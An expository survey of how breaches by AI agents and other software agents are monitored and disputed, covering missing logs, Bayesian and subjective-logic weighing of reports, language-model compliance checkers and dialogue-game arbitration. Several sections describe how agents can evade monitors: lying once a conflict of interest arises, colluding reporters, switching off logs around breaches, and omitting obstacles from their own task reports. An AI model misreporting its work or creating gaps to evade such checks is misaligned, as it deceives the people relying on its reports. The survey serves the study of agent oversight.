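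When the researchers withheld the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an unsupported answer in 26 of the 28 cases, and 22 of those answers were correct. GPT-5.6 Luna gave an unsupported answer in 21 cases and was correct in 12. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels declined to answer in all 28 cases. With the table, the program answered every case correctly, while Sonnet gave a correct, supported answer in 24 and Luna in 21. A monitoring agent that scored Sonnet only on whether its answers were correct would rate it as fairly reliable, but could not tell the 22 correct guesses from the four wrong ones.

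Some missing information cannot be inferred by any method. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, consider an agent that carries out two assignments at once, reading and writing files in one service and messages in another. Ordinary logs record each action but not the assignment it belonged to. Mishra and Sharad prove that the same logs can fit more than one way of dividing the actions between the assignments. If only one assignment allowed the agent to post messages, the logs may not show whether a post was a breach.

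Mishra and Sharad also simulated three kinds of workflow and tried to recover the division afterwards. One method gave nearly unambiguous results, but in two of the workflows it typically recovered only 4% to 6% of an assignment's actions. Two other methods typically recovered all of the actions, but their median ambiguity scores ranged from 130 to more than 100,000, where 1 is unambiguous. Mishra and Sharad recommend recording the assignment when the agent acts.

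Missing context also makes it harder to locate the decisive step in a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model analyse 220 failed runs of AI agent systems. With full records, it identified the responsible agent in 66% of runs and the decisive step in 30%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%.

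If all the logs are gone, the agents' output may still contain clues if someone planted them. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text as the agent writes it. An investigator with the key could attribute 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test that removed every agent's identifier, agent-level attribution fell to 21% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods.

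Reconstruction can also aim to include every action that might have happened, not only those that must have happened. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) takes this approach to incomplete records and distinguishes a missing record from the absence of an action. In a thousand synthetic workflows, its reconstruction included every action that had taken place. Such a list can clear an agent if it contains no forbidden action, but a forbidden action on the list doesn't prove a breach because it may not have happened.

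## Weighing uncertain and dishonest reports

Criado and Such's monitor assumes that its observations are true. In a marketplace, sensors can misread and agents can lie, so a monitor also has to judge how far to trust each report. That depends on how reliable the reporter is and, more than most people expect, on how rare breaches are.

### Why most alarms about a rare breach are false

In a hypothetical marketplace with 10,000 deals, sellers breach 1%. The monitor catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 5% of the deals that sellers honoured.

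| | Breached | Honoured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real. The monitor misjudges few deals, but there are 99 times as many honoured deals as breached ones, so false alarms far outnumber correct ones. Overall accuracy does not show this problem, because the monitor judges about 95% of all deals correctly. A monitor that never flagged anything would judge about 99% correctly.

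Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to extend:

odds of a breach after a report = odds before it × P(report | breach) / P(report | no breach)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. For this monitor's alarm it is 0.90/0.05, or 18. The odds of a breach therefore rise from 1:99 to 18:99, which is again a probability of about 15%.

Suppose a second monitor of the same quality also flags the deal. If its errors are independent of the first monitor's, the odds rise by another factor of 18, to 324:99, and the probability of a breach is about 77%. A third such alarm would bring it to 98%. If the second monitor instead checks the deal and raises no alarm, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.95, and the probability falls to about 2%.

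A second report copied from the first adds no evidence. It would read "breach" whenever the first one did, whether or not there was a breach, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 15%. A partly copied report adds some evidence, but less than an independent one. If the second monitor repeats the first one's answer half the time and checks for itself the other half, two alarms give a probability of only about 25%. Copying can happen without bad intent, for example when two monitors read the same courier's feed.

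### How sure to be before declaring a breach

A probability is not yet a verdict. Let F be the cost of a false finding of breach, M the cost of missing a real one, and p the probability of a breach. Declaring a breach has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and not declaring one has an expected cost of pM. Declaring is cheaper when (1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If wrongly suspending a seller costs £200 and missing a breach costs £40, the threshold is 200/240, or 83%, and it takes three independent alarms to reach it. If the marketplace only holds the seller's payment for a day, a wrongful hold might cost £5. The threshold is then 5/45, or 11%, and a single alarm is enough. The same evidence can therefore justify a mild response but not a severe one. Milosevic and colleagues mention the "balance of probabilities" in English law as a standard for rulings. It puts the threshold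 just above 50%, which suits cases where both errors cost the same.

The marketplace can also pay for more evidence. With the £200 and £40 costs, ignoring a single alarm has an expected cost of about £6, so an investigation certain to settle the matter is worth up to about £6. After two independent alarms, it is worth about £31, because a real breach is now much more likely.

### The 2002 monitor

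These calculations used known error rates, but nobody publishes a trader's error rate, and the parties to a dispute are often the only witnesses. To handle this, Daskalopulu, Dimitrakos and Maibaum proposed in 2002 an artificial controller that follows a contract through a diagram of states. When the controller can't see which state the contract is in, it forms an opinion from what the parties and outside advisers tell it.

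Milosevic and colleagues illustrate the method with a contract between a merchant and an internet provider that hosts the merchant's website for $100 a month. The contract allows two hours of downtime a month caused by the provider's servers and gives the merchant a $10 discount for every further two hours. More than a day of downtime is a breach. If the provider has kept to the terms, the contract moves to a state in which the merchant owes the rent, then to a final state once the merchant pays. If the site was down too long, the contract moves to a state of breach. The controller has to choose between these moves without having watched the server.

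It does so with subjective logic, a calculus that Jøsang set out in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*. As Jøsang (2013) explains in *Subjective Logic*, an opinion about a statement consists of four numbers, (b, d, u, a):

- b is belief, the support for the statement.
- d is disbelief, the support for its opposite.
- u is uncertainty, the weight that the evidence leaves uncommitted.
- a is the base rate, the probability of the statement before there is any evidence.

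Belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u add up to 1. To get a single probability, the controller multiplies u by the base rate a and adds the result to b, which gives the expectation E = b + au. A plain probability of 0.5 could describe either a fair coin, where b and d are both 0.5, or life on some distant planet, where u might be close to 1. Recording u separately distinguishes the two cases.

An opinion can be calculated from r observations in favour of a statement and s against it, with b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2) and u = 2/(r + s + 2). Leaving out the base rate, a reporter with eight accurate reports and no inaccurate ones has a trust opinion of (0.8, 0, 0.2).

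#### Discounting and fusion

The controller first discounts each report by its trust in the reporter. If that trust is (b_T, d_T, u_T) and the reporter's opinion is (b_R, d_R, u_R), the discounted opinion is

- b = b_T × b_R
- d = b_T × d_R
- u = d_T + u_T + b_T × u_R

The controller treats distrust of a reporter as uncertainty about the claim, so it ignores a known liar rather than concluding the opposite of what the liar says. Jøsang also gives a rule that reverses the claim, but it suits only reporters who reliably say the opposite of what they believe.

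The controller then fuses the discounted opinions. For two of them, with k = u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂, the result is

- b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / k
- d = (d₁u₂ + d₂u₁) / k
- u = u₁u₂ / k

Each side's belief is multiplied by the other side's uncertainty, so the more certain opinion counts for more.

In one dispute, the merchant complains that its site was down for two days and blames the provider's server. The provider denies that the server was down. The controller trusts the merchant a good deal and knows little about the provider.

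| | Opinion that the server was down | Trust in the reporter | Discounted opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | (0.9, 0, 0.1) | (0.8, 0, 0.2) | (0.72, 0, 0.28) |
| Provider | (0, 0.8, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) | (0, 0.24, 0.76) |

Here k is 0.28 + 0.76 − 0.28 × 0.76, or about 0.827. The fused belief is 0.72 × 0.76 / 0.827 = 0.662, the disbelief is 0.24 × 0.28 / 0.827 = 0.081, and the uncertainty is 0.257. With a base rate of 0.5, the expectation is 0.662 + 0.5 × 0.257 = 0.790. This is above the example's threshold of 0.7, so the controller finds a breach.

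That finding depends on the base rate, which Milosevic and colleagues leave at the default of 0.5. If outages of this length happen in only 1% of months and the controller uses 0.01 instead, the expectation drops to 0.664 and the controller no longer finds a breach. Even then, the base rate affects only the uncertain part of the opinion, whereas in Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds from the start. A controller that feeds raw alarms into subjective logic as strong beliefs will repeat the mistake of trusting all 585.

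The fusion rule also assumes that reports are independent. If the merchant files its complaint again under another name and the controller trusts that name equally, the expectation rises from 0.79 to 0.87 without any new evidence. Jøsang gives a second rule, averaging fusion, for reports based on the same observations. Under this rule an exact repeat does not change the expectation, but the controller still has to know which rule applies.

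#### Where the trust comes from

A second dispute shows how much one trusted source can affect the outcome. The merchant again reports an outage, and the provider flatly denies it. After adding its own evidence and an adviser's, the arbitrator reaches an expectation of 0.633. This is below 0.7, so it consults the provider's external security auditor, whom it trusts at (0.9, 0, 0.1). The auditor is almost certain that the server ran all month, which lowers the expectation to 0.373, and the merchant has to pay.

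In the CONOISE-G marketplace, Patel and colleagues used a model called TRAVOS to judge reporters by their past accuracy. TRAVOS compares the opinions a reporter gave about other agents with how those agents later behaved, and estimates the probability that the reporter's next opinion will be accurate. The lower that probability, the more TRAVOS moves the opinion towards the starting assumption that every level of performance is equally likely, so an opinion with no chance of being accurate has no effect. Other systems distrust reporters who disagree with the majority, which needs no record of past reports but fails when most reporters are lying.

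Newcomers are a problem for any such system. The discounting rule above gives no weight to a reporter with no record. Jøsang describes a variant that uses the base rate of honesty instead, as a stranger might in a town known for honest citizens. If that rate is 99%, the stranger can end up with a belief of 0.99 in a claim made by someone they know nothing about. Jøsang advises care with this rule, and there is extra reason to avoid it in a marketplace where agents can rejoin under new names.

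### Estimating what happened in a gap

Sometimes the reports are honest but incomplete. *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) uses a hidden Markov model to estimate what happened between samples. The model describes a system that moves between unseen states and produces a visible event in each. It specifies the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and the probability that each state produces each event.

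Their example is a Mars rover. Operators send a command, the rover dispatches it to an instrument, and the instrument reports success or failure. The rule requires every command to eventually succeed without failing first. In their small illustrative model, a dispatched command has a 93% chance of producing a result, and 97% of results are successes.

Suppose the log shows a command and its dispatch, then ends after a gap of exactly one event. The probability that the rover satisfied the rule is 0.93 × 0.97, or about 90%. There is a 3% chance that the missing event was a failure and a 7% chance that no result came. A closed-world monitor would report a violation and be wrong nine times out of ten. The command, dispatch and success could also be an order, a shipment and a delivery.

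For longer logs, the monitor updates a table of probabilities as it reads. Each entry α(i, m) is the probability that the system has produced the events so far and is now in state i, and that the rule's finite-state machine is in state m.

1. When an event arrives, the monitor computes the new α(j, n) by adding up α(i, m) × A(i, j) × B(j, event) over every i and every m that the event would move to n. A(i, j) is the probability of moving from i to j, and B(j, event) is the probability that j produces the event.
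2. When there is a gap, the monitor does this for every event that could have occurred and adds up the results. If it doesn't know how many events are missing, it averages over the possible numbers.
3. At the end, it adds up the entries in which the rule is satisfied and divides by the total.

To test the method, Stoller and colleagues simulated 200 logs of 200 commands each, about half of which contained violations. They hid 47% of the events, learned a six-state model from half of the complete logs, and used the other half for testing. Then they grouped the test cases by estimated probability and checked how often the rule had been satisfied in each group. The estimates were off by 0.02 on average, compared with 0.31 for evaluating the rule on the incomplete logs as if nothing were missing.

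The test conditions were favourable because the monitor knew the length of every gap and which command each missing event belonged to. Stoller and colleagues admit that this is generally unrealistic. The result also describes groups of cases, so it doesn't show which individual commands broke the rule.

*Mind the Gap* (2022) extends the idea to multi-agent systems that a monitor can only partly observe. To turn the estimates into alarms, a designer needs a threshold. Van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, build finite-state monitors that raise an alarm when the probability of an unsafe state exceeds the threshold. Their method guarantees that each monitor is correct for the model. In a contract, the unsafe state would be a breach, and the threshold could depend on how much harm false alarms and missed breaches would each do.

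### When a good record misleads

Oren and colleagues objected in 2004 that the approach of Daskalopulu and colleagues fails with more complex agents. A reporter that has always been honest may lie once it has a conflict of interest, and the controller will believe it because of its record. In the hosting dispute, for example, the auditor may have an excellent record, but it has a conflict of interest because the provider is its client. Collusion, sabotage and failures outside an agent's control can also lead the controller to blame the wrong agents.

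The controller can partly solve this by keeping separate records for reports in which the reporter has a stake. Suppose a courier has made 100 reports, 98 of them accurate, which earns it a trust of (0.96, 0.02, 0.02). Only four of the reports concerned its own late deliveries, and two of those were false. Its trust for such reports should be (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), so they would count for about a third as much. But this works only if the courier has already lied about its own deliveries and been caught. An agent that tells the truth for years and then lies once, when the stakes are highest, has no such record. The controller could limit its trust in a reporter whenever the reporter would gain more from lying than its reputation is worth, but it would have to estimate both amounts.

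Colluding reporters don't provide independent evidence. If the marketplace treated three of them as independent, each as reliable as the reporters in the first example, their reports would raise the probability of a breach to 98%. If it knows that they are linked, it can count their reports as one. Otherwise it can check whether they make the same mistakes. Two independent monitors that each wrongly flag 5% of 9,900 honoured deals should both wrongly flag about 25 of the same deals. If the marketplace later finds 300 shared false alarms, the monitors are not independent. This check again requires a history of reports and a way to learn afterwards which were true, so it doesn't help against new accounts.

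Sabotage and outside failures raise a different difficulty, because the reports may be accurate and still leave the cause unknown. In the hosting dispute, the provider later argues that a denial-of-service attack probably caused the outage. The controller's 0.79 is its confidence that the server was down, whatever the cause. A finer model would give separate probabilities to neglect, an attack and a network fault. This would help if there were evidence to distinguish them, such as traffic records from the day of the outage. Without such evidence, the controller would only be dividing the 0.79 according to its prior assumptions.

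State estimation has a similar weakness. The rover's gaps came from a program that limited monitoring overhead, not from deliberate concealment. If a seller can switch off its log, gaps will be more common around breaches, and a model trained on ordinary orders will fill them with ordinary behaviour. Suppose 1% of orders are breached, and gaps appear in 90% of those but only 2% of honoured orders. A gap alone then raises the probability of a breach to about 31%. A monitor can use this if it knows the two gap rates, but a seller can respond by creating gaps in honoured orders too.

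So the objections mean that a controller needs reasons for trusting a particular statement as well as a score for the agent that made it, but they don't rule out numerical methods. Oren, Norman and Preece later combined reasons and scores in *Argumentation Based Contract Monitoring in Uncertain Domains*, which uses subjective logic inside a framework where the parties argue over the evidence.

### Language models as compliance checkers

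Companies now use language models to check AI agents' logs and decide whether the agents followed the rules. These verdicts, like other reports, can be wrong, and several benchmarks have measured their accuracy.

In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) generated 318 customer-service conversations for airlines, healthcare and insurance. They made the agent break certain guidelines so that they knew where the violations were, and they kept violations that another model had missed. The conversations averaged about 17 turns and four violations. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, flagged between 78% and 84% of the violating turns, depending on the industry. The older GPT-4o flagged between 51% and 57%. GPT-5 judged every turn correctly, including which guideline applied, in only 28% to 47% of conversations. A much smaller model that Yang and colleagues trained for the task did better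 than the leading general models.

GPT-5 also got about 8% of the compliant turns wrong, by flagging them or by naming the wrong guideline. If all of those errors were false flags, and only 1% of turns in real use were violations, about one flag in eleven would be correct. The problem is less visible in the benchmark because more than a fifth of its turns are violations.

The form of the record also matters. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) studied how companies could check stored logs against rules written later. One model reads each log once, without knowing the rules, and writes a short factual account of what the agent did. A second model then checks only that account against each new rule. They tested this method on 900 logs and scored the checkers by AUC, the probability that a checker rates a violating log as more suspicious than a compliant one,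 where guessing scores 0.5.

A model with 12 billion parameters scored 0.78 on rules that combine several facts when given the written account, and 0.71 when given the full log. A model more than twice as large also scored 0.71 with the full log. Most of the gain came from one rule, which forbade emailing anyone the user had not mentioned. The score on that rule rose from 0.59 with the full log to 0.84 with the account, probably because the account puts the recipients and the user's request close together. Checking eight rules with the account also took about a fifth as much text processing as with the full log. However, the larger model with the full log did better on rules for airline and retail agents that required counting orders or adding up payments.

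The accounts missed evidence in long tool outputs and message contents, and some didn't record who took an action. Every later check relies on the same account, so eight checks repeat the same omission and don't count as eight independent readings of the log. Likewise, asking one model the same question twice doesn't produce two independent reports.

Checkers also need to work with rules they have not seen before. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tests this with a benchmark of 60,000 items that pair rules with agent logs. It finds that existing safety filters, which detect harmful content, do not carry over well to checking compliance, which can require noticing that an agent skipped a required step.

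Even a skilled checker will make some errors if it sees only the agent's log. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, study actions that seem proper in the agent's context but break a rule because of a fact recorded elsewhere. For example, an agent might send a file to a colleague who, according to another database, is not cleared to see it. Wu and Gong built a checker that simulates each action on a graph of the organisation's data and tests whether the result would break a rule. It reached 93% accuracy on 600 runs by five leading models, although some kinds of violation remained difficult. The gain comes from giving the checker facts that are missing from the log.

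### What agents leave out of their own reports

The easiest evidence to get about an AI agent's work is the agent's own account of it. That account can be incomplete, for example if the agent leaves out an obstacle that blocked part of the work.

An omission of this kind is hard to catch with a trust score, because everything the agent does say may be true. If a buyer's agent asks for a market report on ten companies and the seller's agent can't open the file on one of them, the seller's agent might deliver the report without mentioning the file. A system like TRAVOS, which compares what agents say with what later happens, would find no false statement to count against the seller's agent.

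A report that mentions no obstacle is weak evidence that the agent met none. Suppose agents meet an obstacle in 10% of tasks and report it 60% of the time. Of 1,000 tasks, 100 involve an obstacle, and agents fail to report it in 40 of them. Those 40 are among the 940 tasks with no reported obstacle, so a report that mentions no obstacle lowers the probability of one from 10% to about 4%. That risk may be acceptable for a news summary but not for a payment. The buyer can estimate the 60% reporting rate only by comparing reports with an independent record, such as a signed log of the agent's tool calls.

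A contract can make omissions easier to deal with by requiring the agent to state, for each item, whether it completed the work and which sources it could not open. An agent that hides a missing file then has to make a false statement, which a monitor can check and count against the agent's record.

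## Settling a disputed breach and finding who is at fault

In 2004, Oren and colleagues proposed letting the accuser and the accused argue their cases before the policing agent. Each side presents evidence and attacks the other's until neither has anything new to add, and then the policing agent rules. An agent that knows why its opponent's log is unreliable has a reason to say so. The policing agent might never have discovered the flaw alone, and a trust score wouldn't have explained it.

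### The rules of a dialogue game

The argument follows a dialogue game, a set of rules about what the participants may state and what follows from each statement. It needs four parts:

- **A language** for statements, such as "A sent the message".
- **Rules about what an agent may state at each stage.** An agent might have to answer a claim by conceding it, denying it or asking for evidence.
- **Rules about the effect of each statement.** In many games, an agent that makes a claim becomes committed to it, and every participant records the commitment.
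- **Rules about how the dialogue starts and ends.**

The policing agent can use the record of commitments to notice when an agent contradicts itself. The rules limit which statements an agent can make, but the agent needs a strategy to choose among them. This strategy could use rules of thumb, planning or a theorem prover.

Somebody also has to assign the burden of proof, which determines who loses if a point stays unproved. A judge normally does this in a human court, so a policing agent needs its own way to assign it.

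### The dispute over a text message

Oren and colleagues show how this works in the dispute between client A and provider B over an undelivered text message to C. The policing agent puts forward the claim that B is in breach, and four points are then in dispute:

| Point in dispute | Evidence and arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did A send the message? | A produces a log, and B calls it a forgery. C confirms that it was expecting a reply from A. | B concedes that A tried to send it |
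| Did B miss its target? | B needs to deliver only 75% of A's messages. A replies that it tolerated earlier failures, but that this one took the rate below 75%. | B concedes |
| Did a network failure stop the message? | The policing agent asks other agents, and few if any had trouble at the time. B suggests that they were on other networks. | B accepts that some may have shared its network |
| Was the memory of C's phone full? | C is unsure. | Open |

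On the first point, A suggests checking its log with the other people it texted. The policing agent declines, because A could have added one false entry to a genuine log. A also argues that the text shows it had a reason to send it, but none of the agents can understand the text. A language model could now read it, although a motive for sending a message doesn't prove that A sent it. C's testimony isn't proof either, since C could have been expecting a reply that A never wrote. But B concedes, which settles the point between the parties despite the weak evidence.

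The policing agent rules for B because A has not conclusively proved a violation.

### Why the provider wins

This ruling is surprising, because B has conceded that A tried to send the message and that the delivery rate fell below 75%, and nobody has disproved the breach. B's only remaining excuses are a network failure, which the evidence counts against, and a full phone, which nobody has confirmed or ruled out. Even if the phone was full, B would still be in breach unless the contract makes an exception for that.

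B wins because the policing agent gives A the burden of proof for the excuses as well. A would have to show that C's phone had room for the message, which A cannot observe. If an agent that raised an excuse had to prove it, B would lose on the same evidence.

The burden of proof therefore decides a case when a monitor's verdict would be "undetermined", although, like holding money in escrow, it doesn't reveal what happened. It also affects what evidence agents keep. If B had to prove that phones were full, it would have a reason to store the error messages they return. B says that A was told about the failure at the time. A's own records might confirm or contradict this, but the policing agent asks only C.

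### A game in which evidence costs money

*A Simple Argumentation Based Contract Enforcement Mechanism* (Oren, Preece and Norman, 2006) turns this idea into a formal game. An argument is a pair (P, c), where the conclusion c holds if all the premises in the set P hold. An argument with no premises asserts a belief. An agent may use an argument only if the premises are already known or follow from other arguments.

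An agent can also probe, which means paying a cost to learn whether a particular fact holds. Facts override beliefs. To work out which statements stand, the game proceeds as follows:

1. Derive everything that follows from the statements so far.
2. If both x and ¬x follow, reject both. If a probe has established one of them, reject only the other.
3. Start again without the rejected statements, so that nothing resting on them survives.
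4. Repeat until nothing changes.

Agents take turns advancing arguments, probing facts or passing, and the game ends when they all pass in succession. An agent wins if it proves all its goals, draws if their status is still unknown, and otherwise loses. Its final score is its payoff for that result minus the cost of its probes.

In a contract dispute, the accused pays the accuser a penalty only if the accuser wins. A draw is therefore as good as a win for the accused, so the accuser carries the burden of proof here too.

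The game also comes with a strategy, in which an agent chooses the move that would give it the highest score if the game ended immediately afterwards. If several moves tie, it picks the one that reveals least to its opponent. Because only probes lower an agent's score, agents argue from their beliefs and probe only when somebody contradicts them.

#### The film service

In the paper's example, a provider streams a film to a customer under a contract with four rules:

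- If the film runs at 25 frames per second, the customer pays.
- If it runs more slowly, the provider gets a first warning.
- If it is the wrong film, the provider gets a second warning.
- If both warnings apply, the provider pays a penalty of 30.

The customer believes that it received the wrong film at too low a frame rate, and the provider disputes both claims. Probing the frame rate costs 5, probing whether the first warning applies costs 10, and probing whether the second applies costs 20. No probe shows directly which film the provider sent.

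The customer starts by making both complaints. The provider says the frame rate was fine, and the two beliefs cancel out. The customer then pays 5 to probe the frame rate, which is cheaper than probing the warning, and proves the first complaint. When the provider denies sending the wrong film, the customer pays 20 and proves that the second warning applies. Neither side has anything more to add. The customer receives 30 after spending 25, a net gain of 5.

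### Breaches that cost too much to prove

If the second probe cost 27 instead of 20, proving the breach would cost 32, more than the penalty. A customer that added up the costs in advance would not try to prove the breach, even though it was real.

Oren, Preece and Norman work through a case of this kind in *Argument Based Contract Enforcement*. The probes cost 7 and 27, and the penalty is again 30. This time the provider starts the dispute by demanding its fee of 10. The customer won't spend 34 to win 30, so it only denies that the frame rate was high enough, which blocks the fee. The provider then pays 7 for a probe, expecting to win, but the result shows that the frame rate was too low. The customer now has to prove only the second complaint, so it pays 27, collects the penalty and nets 3. The provider loses 37, all of which it could have avoided by not demanding the fee.

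The customer in this example seems to plan further ahead than the published strategy allows, since that strategy looks only one move ahead. With probes at 5 and 27, an agent following it would pay 5 for the first probe, because it would win if the provider then gave up. Once the provider denied sending the wrong film, the agent would lose 5 by stopping or 2 by continuing, so it would continue and lose money even though it won the dispute.

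The agents in the second paper also assume that every probe will turn out in their favor. Suppose the customer in the original film example is 80% sure of each complaint, independently, and stops if the first probe goes against it. Its expected result is 0.8 × (0.8 × 30 − 20) − 5, a loss of 1.80. At 90%, it expects to gain 1.30. A dispute with a possible profit of 5 is therefore worth starting only if the customer is rather confident.

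Oren and colleagues regard dropping an unprofitable claim as rational, and suggest that third parties could pursue such claims for the good of the marketplace. Otherwise, a provider that knows the price of each probe can safely commit any breach whose penalty is less than the cost of proving it. A rule that the loser pays the winner's costs would help, but it isn't part of the game. Under that rule, the customer facing costs of 34 would recover them if it won and keep the full 30. If it lost, it would still have to pay its own 34, so leaving aside the provider's costs, it should proceed only if its chance of winning is above 34/64, or about 53%.

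### Limits of the game and the role of the judge

Choosing a move takes exponential time because an agent considers every subset of the arguments it knows, and 20 arguments have more than a million subsets. Oren and colleagues reply that disputes usually involve few clauses. This is plausible for a film service but less so for a long commercial agreement.

A greater limitation is that probes always return the truth and never conflict. The game can't handle the text-message dispute, where B calls A's log a forgery and C can't say what state its phone was in. It also has no degrees of proof, so "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt" are the same standard.

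In the first version, an accuser that doesn't win every issue gets nothing, which Oren and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. The second version lets an agent put a value on each combination of proved and disputed claims. Each paper has a worked example but no experiment, so neither shows how often the game would reach the right ruling or what it would cost a marketplace to run.

Oren and colleagues compare the 2004 design with Henry Prakken's system of formal dialogue games for legal argument. In Prakken's system, the judge is neutral and passive. The parties submit evidence and attack each other's arguments, and the judge never has to prove anything. The policing agent in the 2004 design is a more active judge. It looks for evidence itself and has to defend what it finds, as when B questions its survey of other agents. Oren and colleagues also note that Prakken didn't specify how a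 program should choose its arguments or how the judge should assign the burden of proof.

The 2006 game supplies a strategy, but in other ways it is closer to Prakken's approach. The parties pay for all the evidence, and fixed rules determine the winner. Nobody asks other customers whether the network was down. An active judge can find evidence that neither side would pay for, but the marketplace has to pay for it instead. An active judge may also seem less neutral, because in the text-message dispute the policing agent makes the accusation and then rules on it.

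### Dispute procedures for AI agents

Since 2025, several companies have proposed procedures for disputes between AI agents. Two are draft protocols submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, but neither is a standard.

The draft *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025) describes something close to a dialogue game. The accused agent replies with what it admits, what it denies and any defences, such as force majeure, and can also make a counterclaim. Both sides then submit signed evidence, and a panel of AI or human judges can ask for more evidence before it rules. An agent that doesn't reply may lose by default. The draft expired in April 2026.

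Stone (2026), in *ADRP*, observes that a signed record can prove what an agent did without proving that it did what the user wanted. Software therefore settles disputes about the record, such as a broken signature or an expired authorisation, while arbitrators decide whether the work was good enough. An agent can flag a problem, but only the person or company it represents can file a dispute. For deals up to $1,000, the filing fee is 10% of the price, with a minimum of $1, and a panel of AI arbitrators has four hours to rule. Silence counts as approval, so a buyer normally loses the chance to object after 72 hours.

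In Stone's example, a buyer's agent books a $250 hotel room in Portland, Maine, when the buyer meant Portland, Oregon. The instructions didn't name a state, and the panel blames this ambiguity. It returns $175 to the buyer and lets the hotel's side keep $75. The buyer loses half of the $25 filing fee. But the example doesn't show that the hotel did anything wrong, since the agent received the room it had booked. If the panel had first asked whether the hotel breached its contract, it might well have ruled differently.

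Internet Court's *internetcourt* (2026) contains instructions for a service that was running on a test network, with play money, in March 2026. Two agents agree on a statement, such as "the deliverable meets the agreed specification", and put money in escrow. If they later disagree about whether the statement is true, each submits plain-text evidence once, and a jury of AI models decides for one party or returns "undetermined". The instructions describe "undetermined" as a verdict in which neither party wins, but the escrow then goes to the agent that created the agreement, so the other agent carries the burden of proof and should consider this before accepting the agreement.

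Like Prakken's judge, the jury is also passive. It reads only what the parties write, so a well-written false account could defeat a true one that has no records to support it. A group of 27 companies launched Internet Court as an open standard in July 2026, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026), an article that discloses a commercial link to the subject. COIN360, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that the court's legal standing is unresolved.

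Established arbitrators have been more cautious. Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026) reports that the American Arbitration Association used its AI arbitrator only for construction disputes that could be decided from documents. These disputes avoid much of the difficulty in the text-message case because no witness has to answer questions.

Other proposals address problems that arise before a hearing. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) would bar agents that fail to supply valid records from later tasks, which would discourage an agent from withholding a log that reflects badly on it. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations agree in advance on how to resolve disputes, so that recovery doesn't stall when each side insists its own agent acted correctly. None of the three procedures described above comes with figures on how often its rulings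 are right.

### When a breach is nobody's fault, or somebody else's

A breach means that an agent missed an obligation, but deciding who is at fault also requires explaining why it was missed. A marketplace may need both findings, because a refund can depend on the breach alone, while a mark on an agent's trust record should depend on fault. Otherwise, a reliable provider would lose future work because of somebody else's network failure.

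A contract can include a force majeure clause, which lists events that excuse a party, but the policing agent must still determine whether a listed event happened, whether it prevented performance, and whether the party could have avoided the result. In the text-message dispute, the survey of other agents addressed only the first question. Even if the network had failed at noon, B might have been able to resend the message at 12:05.

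One agent can make another miss a deadline by blocking its performance. If a contract requires delivery and the buyer's server rejects a report that the seller sent on time, the seller has missed its deadline. A buyer that could then collect a refund would have a reason to reject reports. One remedy is to divide the exchange into turns. *Timed Session Types* (2017) describes a monitor for two participants that tracks who must act next and by when. The actions so far always determine which participant, if either, is culpable. In this example, the seller's turn would end when it sent the report, and the buyer would then have to accept it within a set time. The monitor must be able to observe both the sending and the rejection for this to work.

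If a seller's subcontractor fails, the seller can be in breach towards the buyer while the subcontractor is at fault. In a long chain of AI agents, the user can't reasonably check every link. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the user for new authority. It also calls for a permanent record of who delegated what to whom. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests placing responsibility on whoever is best able to prevent, monitor or control the risk. An agent's provider would be responsible for actions outside the user's instructions, and the platform the agent works on would be responsible for faulty authentication.

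**Faulty rules.** An agent can also cause harm by following its rules correctly. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a hypothetical dispute over a €340,000 payment that a compliance agent had blocked. A panel of three people reads the record of the agent's reasoning and finds that the agent applied the written rule correctly. The remedy is to change the rule, since penalising the agent would only discourage it from following instructions.

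Joint obligations are harder, because one agent's failure can hide another's.

### Two robots and one package

*Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2023) studies two robots, 0 and 1, that must lift a package together. At each step, each robot either tries to lift or doesn't, and the lift succeeds only if both try. The obligation O₀(lift) makes robot 0 mainly responsible for the lift but also requires robot 1 to cooperate.

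The obligation can fail in three ways: neither robot tries, only robot 1 tries, or only robot 0 tries. Robot 0 is to blame in the first two cases, and its failure to try releases robot 1 from any duty to help. Robot 1 is to blame in the third. Kharraz and colleagues call this passive blame, because a robot neglected to act. Active blame is for attempting something forbidden. For example, if the contract forbids robot 0 to lift, robot 0 is to blame when both robots try and the lift succeeds.

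Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* bases responsibility on causation, without considering who owed a duty. An agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that agent's choice. An agent that did not cause the outcome has a responsibility of 0. When a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter's responsibility is 1. After an 11–0 win, five other votes would have to change first, so each supporter's responsibility is 1/6.

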